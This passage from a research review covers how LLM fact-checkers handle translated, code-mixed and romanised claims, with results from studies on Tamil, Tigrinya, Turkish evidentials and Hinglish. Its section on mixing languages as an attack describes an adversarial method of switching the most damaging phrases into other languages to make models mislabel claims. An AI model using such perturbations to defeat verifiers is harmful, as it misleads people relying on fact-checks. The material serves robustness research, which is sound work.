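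The study therefore only weakly supports the remark in *Fair Fact-Checking*, which cites 2024 work by Singhal and colleagues, that translation pipelines introduce their own disparities. They may well do so, but other sources provide better evidence.

### Why Tamil came out ahead

A second study from the same year seems to contradict the first. In *Multilingual Fact-Checking using LLMs*, Singhal, Law and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 500 X-Fact claims in each of five languages. Half the claims were true, and the models were again given no evidence. GPT-4o was right on 68% of the Tamil claims and 42% of the Spanish ones. Accuracy fell as a language's share of web content rose (correlation −0.92). The researchers suggest that Tamil text online, though scarce, is of higher quality, while Spanish training data contain more noise.

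The difficulty of the claims could explain the correlation at least as well as the amount of text. Where X-Fact had too few plainly true or false claims in a language, the team added claims rated "mostly true", "mostly false" or "partly true" and relabelled them as true or false. These make up 46% of the Spanish set and 7% of the Tamil set. The Tamil claims also come from a site that debunks social-media rumours, whereas many of the Italian ones are statements by politicians. A rumour about a miracle cure is easier to judge than a half-right statistic. With five languages and different claims in each, the correlation can't separate the effects of text amount and claim difficulty.

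The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Singhal, Shao and colleagues tested the same claims before and after translation, while Singhal, Law and colleagues compared Tamil claims with unrelated Spanish ones. A model can do well on an easy set of Tamil claims and still do better when they are translated into English. The second study did not test this because it never translated the claims.

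The paper did test an intermediate approach, in which the claim stays in its own language but the model works through it in two prompted steps. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42% to 54% in Spanish but lowered it from 68% to 61% in Tamil. Unanswered claims account for part of both changes.

### Translating the claim, the evidence or both

Both 2024 studies tested claims without evidence. In practice, a verifier also has to read the pages its search returns, and if a page is in Tigrinya, translating only the claim is not enough because the page needs translating too.

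*ORBIT* allows a comparison of the options because it paired claims and evidence in nine languages. It used Google's software to translate English originals into the other eight, so the results for Qwen3-VL 4B show roughly what a perfect translation back into English would achieve. Guessing among the three labels gives about 33%.

| Accuracy | Neither in English | Claim in English | Evidence in English | Both in English |
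|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 54.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| Javanese | 45.2% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| Welsh | 42.5% | 43.2% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| Māori | 35.4% | 38.7% | 42.8% | 55.0% |
| Tigrinya | 35.0% | 37.0% | 40.1% | 55.0% |

Translating only the claim into English gains 1 to 3 points in the four low-resource languages, and translating only the evidence gains 3 to 7. Translating both gains 10 to 20, more than the two separate gains combined, probably because the model can then match the wording of the claim against the wording of the evidence.

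Real translation recovered very little of this. When a small open translation model translated everything into English, accuracy with low-resource evidence rose by an average of 0.7 points, and run time roughly doubled. Self-translation gained 0.8 points and took 20 times as long as checking the original. Two other small models gained between 0.3 and 2.7 points. The evidence passages were often longer than anything in the translator's training data, which probably made the translations worse. Some of the accuracy may also have been impossible to recover, because translating back into English could not restore information that Google's system lost when translating into Tigrinya. *ORBIT*'s own method, which adds a fixed correction to the model's hidden states, gained 2.1 points with 19% more run time.

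### Shah's Greek and Romanian claims

Shah used GPT-4o-mini to translate the claims into English and reports far larger gains on clean evidence, meaning fact-checking articles with the sentences that gave away the verdict removed.

| Accuracy | Original claim | Translated claim | English set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Romanian | 17.89% | 50.53% | 80.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Greek | 24.74% | 64.21% | 80.00% |
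| Qwen 2.5 7B, Romanian | 34.21% | 42.63% | 58.42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Greek | 46.84% | 51.05% | 58.42% |

Shah describes translating the claims but doesn't mention translating the articles. If the articles stayed in Romanian, translating only the one-sentence claim nearly tripled Llama's score, so its original failure can't have been mainly an inability to read Romanian evidence. If the articles were translated too, the experiment can't show which translation raised the score.

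Because Shah counted only "refuted" as correct, translation may have made Llama more likely to answer "refuted" without improving its judgement much. The ratings of its explanations suggest this for Romanian. On a five-point scale, DeepSeek R1's rating of Llama's logic rose from 2.5 to 2.6 and GPT-4.1's from 2.6 to 2.7. In Greek, the logic ratings rose by 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, so some of the improvement there looks real. Qwen's gain in Greek was 8 claims out of 190 and could be chance.

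Shah attributes part of the remaining gap to 80% to context lost in translation. The data can't support this, because the English set contains different claims. Even a perfectly translated Romanian claim could be harder to verify than the average English one. Measuring the loss would require scoring professional translations of the same Romanian claims alongside the machine translations.

Shah also ran the damaged-evidence tests on translated claims, but published those scores only as charts. It is therefore still unclear whether translation reduces the drop in scores caused by damaged evidence.

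### When translation pays

Llama gained much more from translation than Qwen did, and it had been much weaker in both languages to begin with. A little arithmetic shows why that should be common. Let *r* be the share of translations that leave the correct verdict unchanged, and assume that the verifier gets every other claim wrong. Then

accuracy after translation = *r* × accuracy in English,

so translation helps only if *r* is greater than the accuracy in the original language divided by the accuracy in English.

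On AfrIFact's health claims, GPT-5.2 scored 88% in English and 77% in Wolof when given the full document. Translating the Wolof claims into English would therefore improve accuracy as long as translation errors spoiled fewer than one in eight otherwise correct verdicts (1 − 77/88). In Swahili, where GPT-5.2 scored 85%, the limit is about one in thirty. For Gemma-3-27B, which scored 84% in English and averaged 58% in the African languages, it is nearly one in three. The closer a model's accuracy in the original language is to its accuracy in English, the better the translation must be to help.

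Vykopal and colleagues found that when models matched posts to earlier fact-checks, English translation helped most of them but hurt Command R+, which had trained on more languages. Translation can also help with Chinese, which is hardly a low-resource language. In *MedFact* (2025), a test of finding errors in Chinese medical texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score rose from 0.62 to 0.67 after translation into English. Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, a Chinese model, gained less. It caught more errors in English but also wrongly flagged more correct medical text.

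### How a translation changes the verdict

These three invented cases show how it can happen. Good current systems would avoid some of these errors.

| Original and meaning | Faulty English | Evidence | Right verdict | Verdict on the faulty English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Belediye başkanı istifa etmiş.* (Turkish: "The mayor has reportedly resigned.") | The mayor resigned. | Local radio reported a resignation, but the mayor is still in office. | Supported, though misleading | Refuted |
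| उसने बैंक को चूना लगाया। (Hindi: "He swindled the bank.") | He put lime on the bank. | A court convicted him of defrauding the bank. | Supported | Not enough evidence |
| विद्यासागर सेतु 1992 में खुला। (Hindi: "Vidyasagar Setu opened in 1992.") | The Ocean of Knowledge Bridge opened in 1992. | The search finds no such bridge. | Supported | Not enough evidence |

Turkish speakers describing a past event normally choose between the verb endings *-di*, for something they witnessed or vouch for, and *-miş*, for something they heard or inferred. English has no equivalent of *-miş* and needs an extra word like "reportedly", which a translator can easily leave out.

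The ending can also show how much the speaker trusts the source. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences attributed either to a reliable source, such as a text message from the city, or to a doubtful one, such as the lady next door. Among answers with one of the two endings, *-miş* made up 32% after reliable sources and 48% after doubtful ones. The ten language models they tested mostly failed to follow this pattern. Gemma-3-27B shifted in the right direction but still chose *-di* 89% of the time after doubtful sources. Although the models were writing Turkish rather than translating it, the results give some reason to doubt that self-translation would keep the distinction.

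The opposite error appears in the second 2024 study. A Turkish entry labelled false reads, in effect, "the claim that 12,000-year-old tunnels run from Scotland to Turkey". The printed English begins "It is claimed that", which makes the sentence true, because people do claim it. In the same figure, a Portuguese claim that people who retire earlier earn more appears beside the English "Only the female Aedes aegypti bites", a fact about mosquitoes, probably because of a copying error. Both sentences are labelled "true", so a verifier given the English could check the wrong claim and still be scored as correct.

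A translation can spell names correctly and still attribute an event to the wrong person. In July 2025, the office of Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his respects to the late actress B. Saroja Devi. Mukesh (2025) reported in *Facebook Translation Error Declares Karnataka CM Siddaramaiah Dead* that Meta's automatic English translation read "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". CNN (2025) found that by that Friday the translation described the dead actress as paying the last respects. The Indian site DigitEye fact-checked the rumour created by the mistranslation.

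### Catching the error

A verifier that gets only the English can't detect what the translation changed. "Sue forgave her ex-husband" reads fluently whether the Turkish verb was *affetti* (she forgave him) or *affetmiş* (apparently she did). When two different claims become the same English sentence, even a perfect verifier must give them the same verdict. That verdict may also have high confidence, since the evidence can settle the English sentence beyond doubt.

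Someone therefore has to check the translation before the verdict, or give the verifier the original. Translating the English back and comparing the result with the original could reveal a lost *-miş*. This method is much worse at catching mistranslated idioms, because a word-for-word translation can turn back into the original phrase. Software can also check that every name and number appears in the translation. That would flag the Ocean of Knowledge Bridge but not the Siddaramaiah post, where the translation kept both names and changed only their roles.

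Automatic quality scores are another option, though the existing evidence for them is poor. Singhal, Shao and colleagues used CometKiwi, a model that rates translations without comparing them to a human version. Google's Turkic translations scored 0.89 on average, above the 0.80 to 0.83 for the language models' own, yet five of the six models judged Turkic claims more accurately from their own translations. Google's Romance translations averaged only 0.67, below its Georgian ones, which is odd enough to suggest a technical fault.

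Bilingual readers can't be relied on to catch translation errors either. In *Machine translation*, Tosun (2024) showed 36 Turkish–English bilinguals pairs of sentences, half with planted errors about the source of the information. The score was the share of correct translations they accepted minus the share of faulty ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. People who had learned English after age 12 scored 0.95 on Turkish sentences with *-di* but −0.22 on sentences with *-miş*. Those who had learned it earlier scored 0 on sentences with *-miş*. Because Tosun planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often translation systems make them. People also make these errors when they translate. In *Lost in translation, apparently*, Tosun and Filipović (2022) found that bilinguals translated second-hand information less correctly than first-hand information in both directions.

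Keeping the original in the prompt beside the English adds little text and may work better than using the translation alone. The verifier can then use the English to find and read evidence, and check the Turkish for the verb ending. Tests on other tasks give some support for mixing languages in a prompt. *Beyond English* (2025) reports that translating only selected parts of the prompt beat translating all of it in 92% of the languages tested and translating none of it in 90%, with the largest gains in low-resource languages. The tasks included question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but not fact-checking. Some of the gain may also come from picking the best of several combinations.

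A more cautious system could judge the claim in both the original language and English, and send disagreements to a person. This would cost about twice as much and would work only where the verifier handles the original language reasonably well. Qwen3-VL 4B was close to guessing with evidence in Tigrinya, so most disagreements between its two verdicts would be false alarms.

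## How verifiers handle code-mixed and romanised posts

Translating a claim into English is harder when part of it is already in English. A typical Hinglish post might read "Sarkar ne petrol ka tax double kar diya", meaning "The government has doubled the tax on petrol." The grammar is Hindi, three words are English, and everything is in Latin letters. Many Indians type this way most of the time. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health organisation and found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters.

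### Spelling, fragments and shared words

One of those messages reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. A more careful typist would write "karna chahiye" for "krna chaiye" and "kya nahi" for "ky ni", and an exact-word search would not match the two sets of spellings.

The tokeniser may also cut odd spellings into many small pieces, as it does with text in rare scripts. The evidence that this lowers scores is mixed. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tested translation and the detection of subjective statements. Romanised Bangla took fewer tokens overall than Bangla script, yet every model did worse on it. However, in four fine-tuned open models, sentences that romanisation split into more pieces tended to lose more quality. Fragmentation probably explains some but not all of the loss.

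Some strings are words in both English and romanised Hindi. "The" is also the romanised Hindi for "were", and a test sentence in *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses it both ways. In the petrol post, "kar" is part of the verb "did", but "kar" is also Hindi for "tax", and the two are spelled the same in Devanagari.

The evidence is usually neither code-mixed nor romanised. A government notice might mention "excise duty" in formal English, and a Hindi newspaper might write about पेट्रोल पर कर. The verifier has to connect both with "petrol ka tax" in the post.

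### The code-mixing index

Researchers measure how mixed a text is with the code-mixing index:

index = 100 × (1 − words in the largest language / all language-tagged words).

The index excludes numbers and other words that belong to no language. The petrol post has five Hindi words (sarkar, ne, ka, kar, diya) and three English ones (petrol, tax, double), so its index is 100 × (1 − 5/8) = 37.5. Text in one language scores 0, and text split evenly between two scores 50, the maximum for two languages.

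The index depends on how words are tagged. Hindi borrowed "petrol" long ago, and tagging it as Hindi lowers the index to 25. The formula also ignores word order, so a Hindi sentence followed by an English one can score the same as a sentence that switches at every other word. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, therefore add the number of switches to the count of minority-language words. The petrol post switches language four times, so it would score (3 + 4)/8, or 87.5 on the same scale. Index values from different papers are often not comparable.

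### HiFACT and its model

HiFACT contains 1,500 claims made by chief ministers in 28 Indian states. Thakur and colleagues took the claims from speeches, interviews and social media posts, and attached evidence that they had collected and checked by hand. English makes up 55% of the claims' text, so their pooled code-mixing index is about 45.

HiFACTMix turns each claim into a list of numbers with MuRIL, a Google language model for Indian languages. A small classifier then picks one of four labels. A search step finds the stored piece of evidence most similar to the claim, and another language model writes an explanation. As described, the search is an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, though the paper calls it "quantum-inspired".

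The system scored 84.3% accuracy and 82.1 macro-F1 on about 300 test claims, a fifth of the dataset. The best baseline, CM-BERT, which was trained on code-mixed text, scored 75.2% and 71.3. The other baselines included mBERT and VerT5erini, a fact-checking model trained on English. With a test set of this size, the 9-point lead in accuracy is probably not due to chance.

The source of the lead is less clear. In the description of the method, the classifier gets only the claim, and the search runs afterwards to support the verdict. But the results section attributes 5.8 points of accuracy to the search. If the verdict does come from the claim alone, the model may have learned which topics or ministers go with which label.

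HiFACT has no Hindi or English versions of its claims, so it can't show how code-mixing affects accuracy. Its evidence is also code-mixed, with 48% of tokens in English, so it doesn't test how well verifiers match a Hinglish post to a page in standard Hindi or English. Thakur and colleagues didn't test a prompted language model.

### Headlines and tweets from Jadavpur University

Pal, Jana and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Fact-Checking*, built a dataset at Jadavpur University that allows some comparison between languages. It has 597 pairs of claims and evidence in English, 410 in Hindi, 489 in Bengali and 321 in romanised Hinglish. The English, Hindi and Bengali claims are news headlines. No news site publishes in Hinglish, so the team used real tweets from an earlier dataset for the Hinglish claims.

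Three language models each wrote a paragraph of evidence for every claim, and annotators looked for a fourth in reputable sources. The annotators then chose the best of the four and marked the claim as supported or refuted. Too few claims were refuted, because headlines from reputable outlets are mostly true. The team therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite some of the evidence to contradict the headline.

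The researchers fine-tuned five small multilingual models on all four languages together. They also tried a simple rule that marks a claim as supported if enough of its words appear in the same order in the evidence. The table shows macro-F1 on the half of the data kept for testing.

| | English | Hindi | Bengali | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching rule | 68 | 69 | 71 | 56 |
| mDistilBERT | 85 | 65 | 76 | 78 |
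| mBERT | 83 | 75 | 86 | 60 |
| XLM-R | 87 | 73 | 84 | 77 |
| MuRIL | 77 | 74 | 82 | 37 |
| IndicBERTv2 | 80 | 80 | 86 | 73 |

The best Hinglish score is 9 points below the best English one. But XLM-R and mDistilBERT both scored higher on Hinglish than on Hindi, so mixed text isn't always harder. The abstract names XLM-R as the best model for Hinglish, but mDistilBERT scores slightly higher in the table. With only 162 Hinglish test claims, chance can move a score by about 6 points either way, so this small gap is little evidence that either model is better.

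In Pal and colleagues' study, MuRIL marked 76 of the 85 supported claims as refuted, and its accuracy was 43%, worse than a coin toss. A failed training run seems a more likely cause than romanised mixed text, which is their explanation. HiFACTMix uses the same MuRIL model and labels 84% of Hinglish claims correctly, choosing among four labels.

The word-matching rule shows the spelling problem more clearly because it can't learn anything about Hinglish. It scored 12 to 14 points lower in Hinglish than in the other languages. Its designers had also set the reward for each matching word at 8 for Hinglish, compared with 2.5 or 3 for the others, presumably because so few words matched.

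This dataset doesn't isolate the effect of code-mixing either. The Hinglish claims are tweets and the others are headlines, so they differ in style and topic as well as in language and script. The models also trained on 1,266 English pairs, most of them written entirely by GPT-3.5, but only 159 Hinglish ones.

Few other datasets could fill the gap. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of resources for Indian languages, lists misinformation datasets in Tamil, Malayalam, Urdu, Hindi and several other languages, but describes only a Manipuri dataset as romanised.

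### The same questions with and without mixing

Tests outside fact-checking separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of topic by changing only the wording of each question. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took three standard multilingual tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge and inference, the last of which is closest to fact-checking. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to replace nouns with their equivalents from another language, then tested eight models. The table shows average accuracy for five of the models with English and Arabic.

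| | Plain English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Plain Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% | 48% | 35% |
| ALLaM 7B | 58% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69% | 65% | 66% | 63% |

English questions became harder when they contained Arabic nouns, while English nouns made Arabic questions easier. Every score on mixed text fell between the scores on all-English and all-Arabic text. Mixing itself may therefore not be harmful here, and accuracy could simply depend on how much of the text is in the model's better language.

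Mixing languages can slightly lower a model's score when it is about equally good in both. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 69% in English and 68% in French, but 65% on English questions with French nouns. Its score did not drop on French questions with English nouns.

Hindi wasn't among the languages tested. Hinglish usually puts English words into Hindi grammar, as the petrol post does, so it resembles the third column more than the second. If the pattern holds for Hindi, a Hinglish claim should be slightly easier to verify than the same claim in pure Hindi, provided both are in the same script.

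Mohamed and colleagues also tried telling the models that the text was mixed. This raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score to between 70% and 72%, above its score on plain English, but cut Llama 3.1 70B's score on English with Chinese nouns from 67% to 50%. They didn't test the longer prompt on unmixed questions, so its effect may have little to do with mixing. Mixing had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 11 points, and fine-tuning the model on mixed text recovered 3 to 4 points.

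A January 2026 study by Winata and colleagues is closer to closed-book verification. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite 1,000 short factual questions as mixtures of English and 12 other languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. Scores were about 11% lower on average than in plain English. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 to 36.8, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, fell from 28.3 to 22.2. The study didn't test the questions in plain Hindi or Bengali, so the drop could come from the other language rather than from the mixing.

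GPT-4.1 scored lowest on Toba Batak, at 33.6. The low score may reflect the quality of the questions rather than the model's ability, because native speakers rated the Batak questions only about 2.7 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning.

*Indi-RomCoM* tests newer models on seven tasks, using romanised text that mixes English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil at three levels. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% in English, 63.4% at the lightest level of mixing and 61.2% at the heaviest. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 61.4% to 54.1%. Giving the models three worked examples raised accuracy by 7 to 8% but left the gap to English about the same.

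These figures need some caution because three different models have identical scores in every column of the results table, which points to a copying error. The mixing levels are also uneven, and the inference task, which is the most like fact-checking, contains hardly any mixing. On the paper's measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the inference sentences average only 0.004 at the "25%" level and 0.138 at the "75%" level.

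### Hinglish answers and truth probes

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, from September 2026, compares code-mixed text with plain Hindi, which the other studies do not. Three models answered questions about a passage in English, Hindi or synthetic Hinglish, made by replacing about 40% of the Hindi content words with English ones. An answer counted as faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer.

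| Answers scored as faithful | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

All three models gave far more answers scored as false in Hindi and Hinglish than in English. Hinglish was no worse than Hindi, so mixing the two languages did not widen the gap with English.

The size of that gap is doubtful. The answers were in the passage, and it's hard to believe that Mistral found fewer than one in a hundred of them. The instructions were in English and didn't say which language to answer in, so a model could have answered "Kolkata" where the reference had कोलकाता. That answer would share no words with the reference and would count as wrong. About half of the Hindi questions also have no English counterpart.

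The same problem affects the study's main result. Linear probes trained on English or Hindi answers could tell faithful Hinglish answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99, and the Hindi-trained probes did better in every comparison. But if many "false" answers were simply in English, a probe could score well by detecting the language of the answer, so these scores are not clear evidence that models represent truth similarly across languages. Language detection would also explain why probes worked better within Hindi (0.95 to 0.99) than within English (0.76 to 0.89). Mistral gave only 17 faithful answers to 2,242 Hindi questions, so its Hindi figures are very uncertain.

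### Hindi in Latin letters

Romanisation can cause errors even when the text contains no English. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into six South Asian languages, each written in both its own script and Latin letters. Language models then sorted the questions by urgency. Their F1 scores were on average 5.4 points lower in Latin letters than in the native scripts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about 3 points.

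For the real WhatsApp messages, the labels were "emergency", "non-emergency" and "insufficient information". The four best models wrongly chose "insufficient information" for 13% of non-emergencies written in native script and 25% of those written in Latin letters. A verifier might use "not enough evidence" in the same way, and so fail to judge romanised claims more often than it misjudges them.

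How well the models interpreted the messages varied by language. GPT-5.1 reviewed the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote before each wrong answer to a translated question. According to this review, Qwen had interpreted the question correctly in 92% of these cases in romanised Hindi, but in only about 31% in Telugu and Kannada. A small fix might therefore be enough for Hindi, while Telugu and Kannada probably need more training text.

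The gap also differs between models. In Winata and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 scored within a point of its native-script result in all four Indian languages they romanised. GPT-OSS 120B lost 4 to 5 points in Bengali and Marathi.

Converting romanised text back to its native script helped in one study but not in the other. When GPT-4o converted the romanised WhatsApp messages, Qwen3-80B's F1 score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost the same as for messages originally in native script. *5-Dialects-BN* used a fixed letter table for the conversion instead. Gemini's translation score was 62.1 for Bangla script, 57.8 for romanised text and 55.6 for the text converted back. The table got 14% to 21% of characters wrong, whereas a language model can use the rest of the sentence to work out which word the writer meant.

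GPT-4o caught 64% of emergencies in the original romanised messages, but only 52% when it had to convert every message and reason step by step. When Khullar and colleagues applied this process only to messages first labelled "insufficient information", GPT-4o caught 69% of emergencies, and its F1 score rose from 75.9 to 82.5. A fact-checking system could do the same with claims it labels "not enough evidence".

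### Mixing languages as an attack

An attacker can choose which words to switch into another language. Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, tested such an attack on natural language inference models, using pairs of English sentences. Their program translated each sentence into many languages and lined up the translations with the original. Then, for each phrase in turn, it tried the translated versions and kept the one that most increased the model's error.

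In one example, the first sentence mentions two or three aircraft arriving each week, and the second claims that none ever arrive. The model correctly labelled this a contradiction. After the program translated "there are never any" into Chinese and parts of the first sentence into Russian and Swahili, the model labelled the second sentence as following from the first.

The table shows the accuracy of XLM-R large, the most robust model they tested.

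| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmixed sentences | 79.9% |
| Random phrases switched | 75.0% |
| Most damaging phrases switched, 14 languages available | 8.2% |
| Most damaging phrases switched, Hindi only, in Devanagari | 61.4% |
| Most damaging phrases switched, Hindi only, in Latin letters | 42.0% |

The unmixed score of 79.9% is an average across 15 languages. The model learned the task from English examples, so it probably scored higher on plain English. If so, the drops from its plain English score are larger than the drops from 79.9%.

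A word-by-word version of the attack, which used bilingual dictionaries, cut accuracy from 81.1% to 28.3% with 13 languages and from 80.6% to 8.8% with 31. Almost nobody writes sentences in five languages, so the Hindi results are more relevant to real posts. Writing the Hindi in Latin letters made the attack much more effective.

Some of the damage may come from flaws in the attack. Tan and Joty acknowledge that their phrase matching sometimes picks the wrong words and that they can't guarantee a sentence keeps its meaning.

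Training a smaller version of XLM-R on randomly mixed sentences raised its accuracy against a new attack using Hindi and Urdu from 29% to 48%. Its score on unmixed sentences rose too. Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, found a similar weakness in models for voice assistants. Switching languages word by word cut the share of requests that the models interpreted without error from 83% to 14%.

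No published study appears to have repeated this kind of attack on a prompted verifier. *Lost in the Mix* comes closest to the random version. Randomly switching about a fifth of the words lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by only 2 to 3 points. Random switching also lowered XLM-R's score by only 5 points, but the score collapsed when the program could search for the most damaging phrases. Leite and colleagues saw the same pattern with persuasive rewrites in English. The small losses that current models show on ordinary mixed text are therefore poor evidence that they would withstand a deliberate attack.

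### Does synthetic mixing resemble real posts?

Most of these studies used mixed text written by a program or a language model. Language models can now write convincing Hinglish. In Winata and colleagues' study, native speakers rated the naturalness of GPT-5.2's Hinglish questions 4.9 out of 5 when they followed Hindi grammar, and 4.5 when they were also romanised. Other language pairs scored much lower, with the best French–English version at 3.2.

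Across all languages, questions built on English grammar were rated the least natural (3.0, against 3.9 for those built on the other language's grammar), but models scored slightly higher on them (14.9 against 14.4). Tests that put foreign words into English sentences may therefore make models look a little better than they would on real posts.

Even natural-sounding synthetic text tends to be tidier than what people type. People use spellings that aren't in a dictionary, such as "krna chaiye", and switch scripts in unexpected places. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a collection of real Hinglish, includes an example with the Hindi words "kal mujhe" in Latin letters and the English word "office" in Devanagari. Programs that swap words from a list wouldn't normally produce this mix of scripts.

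HiFACT's claims are real, but many came from speeches and interviews, so whoever wrote them down chose the spelling. The Jadavpur tweets are more like the posts a verifier would check on social media. *COMI-LINGUA* contains 376,000 annotated examples in both scripts, and researchers could search it for claims worth checking.
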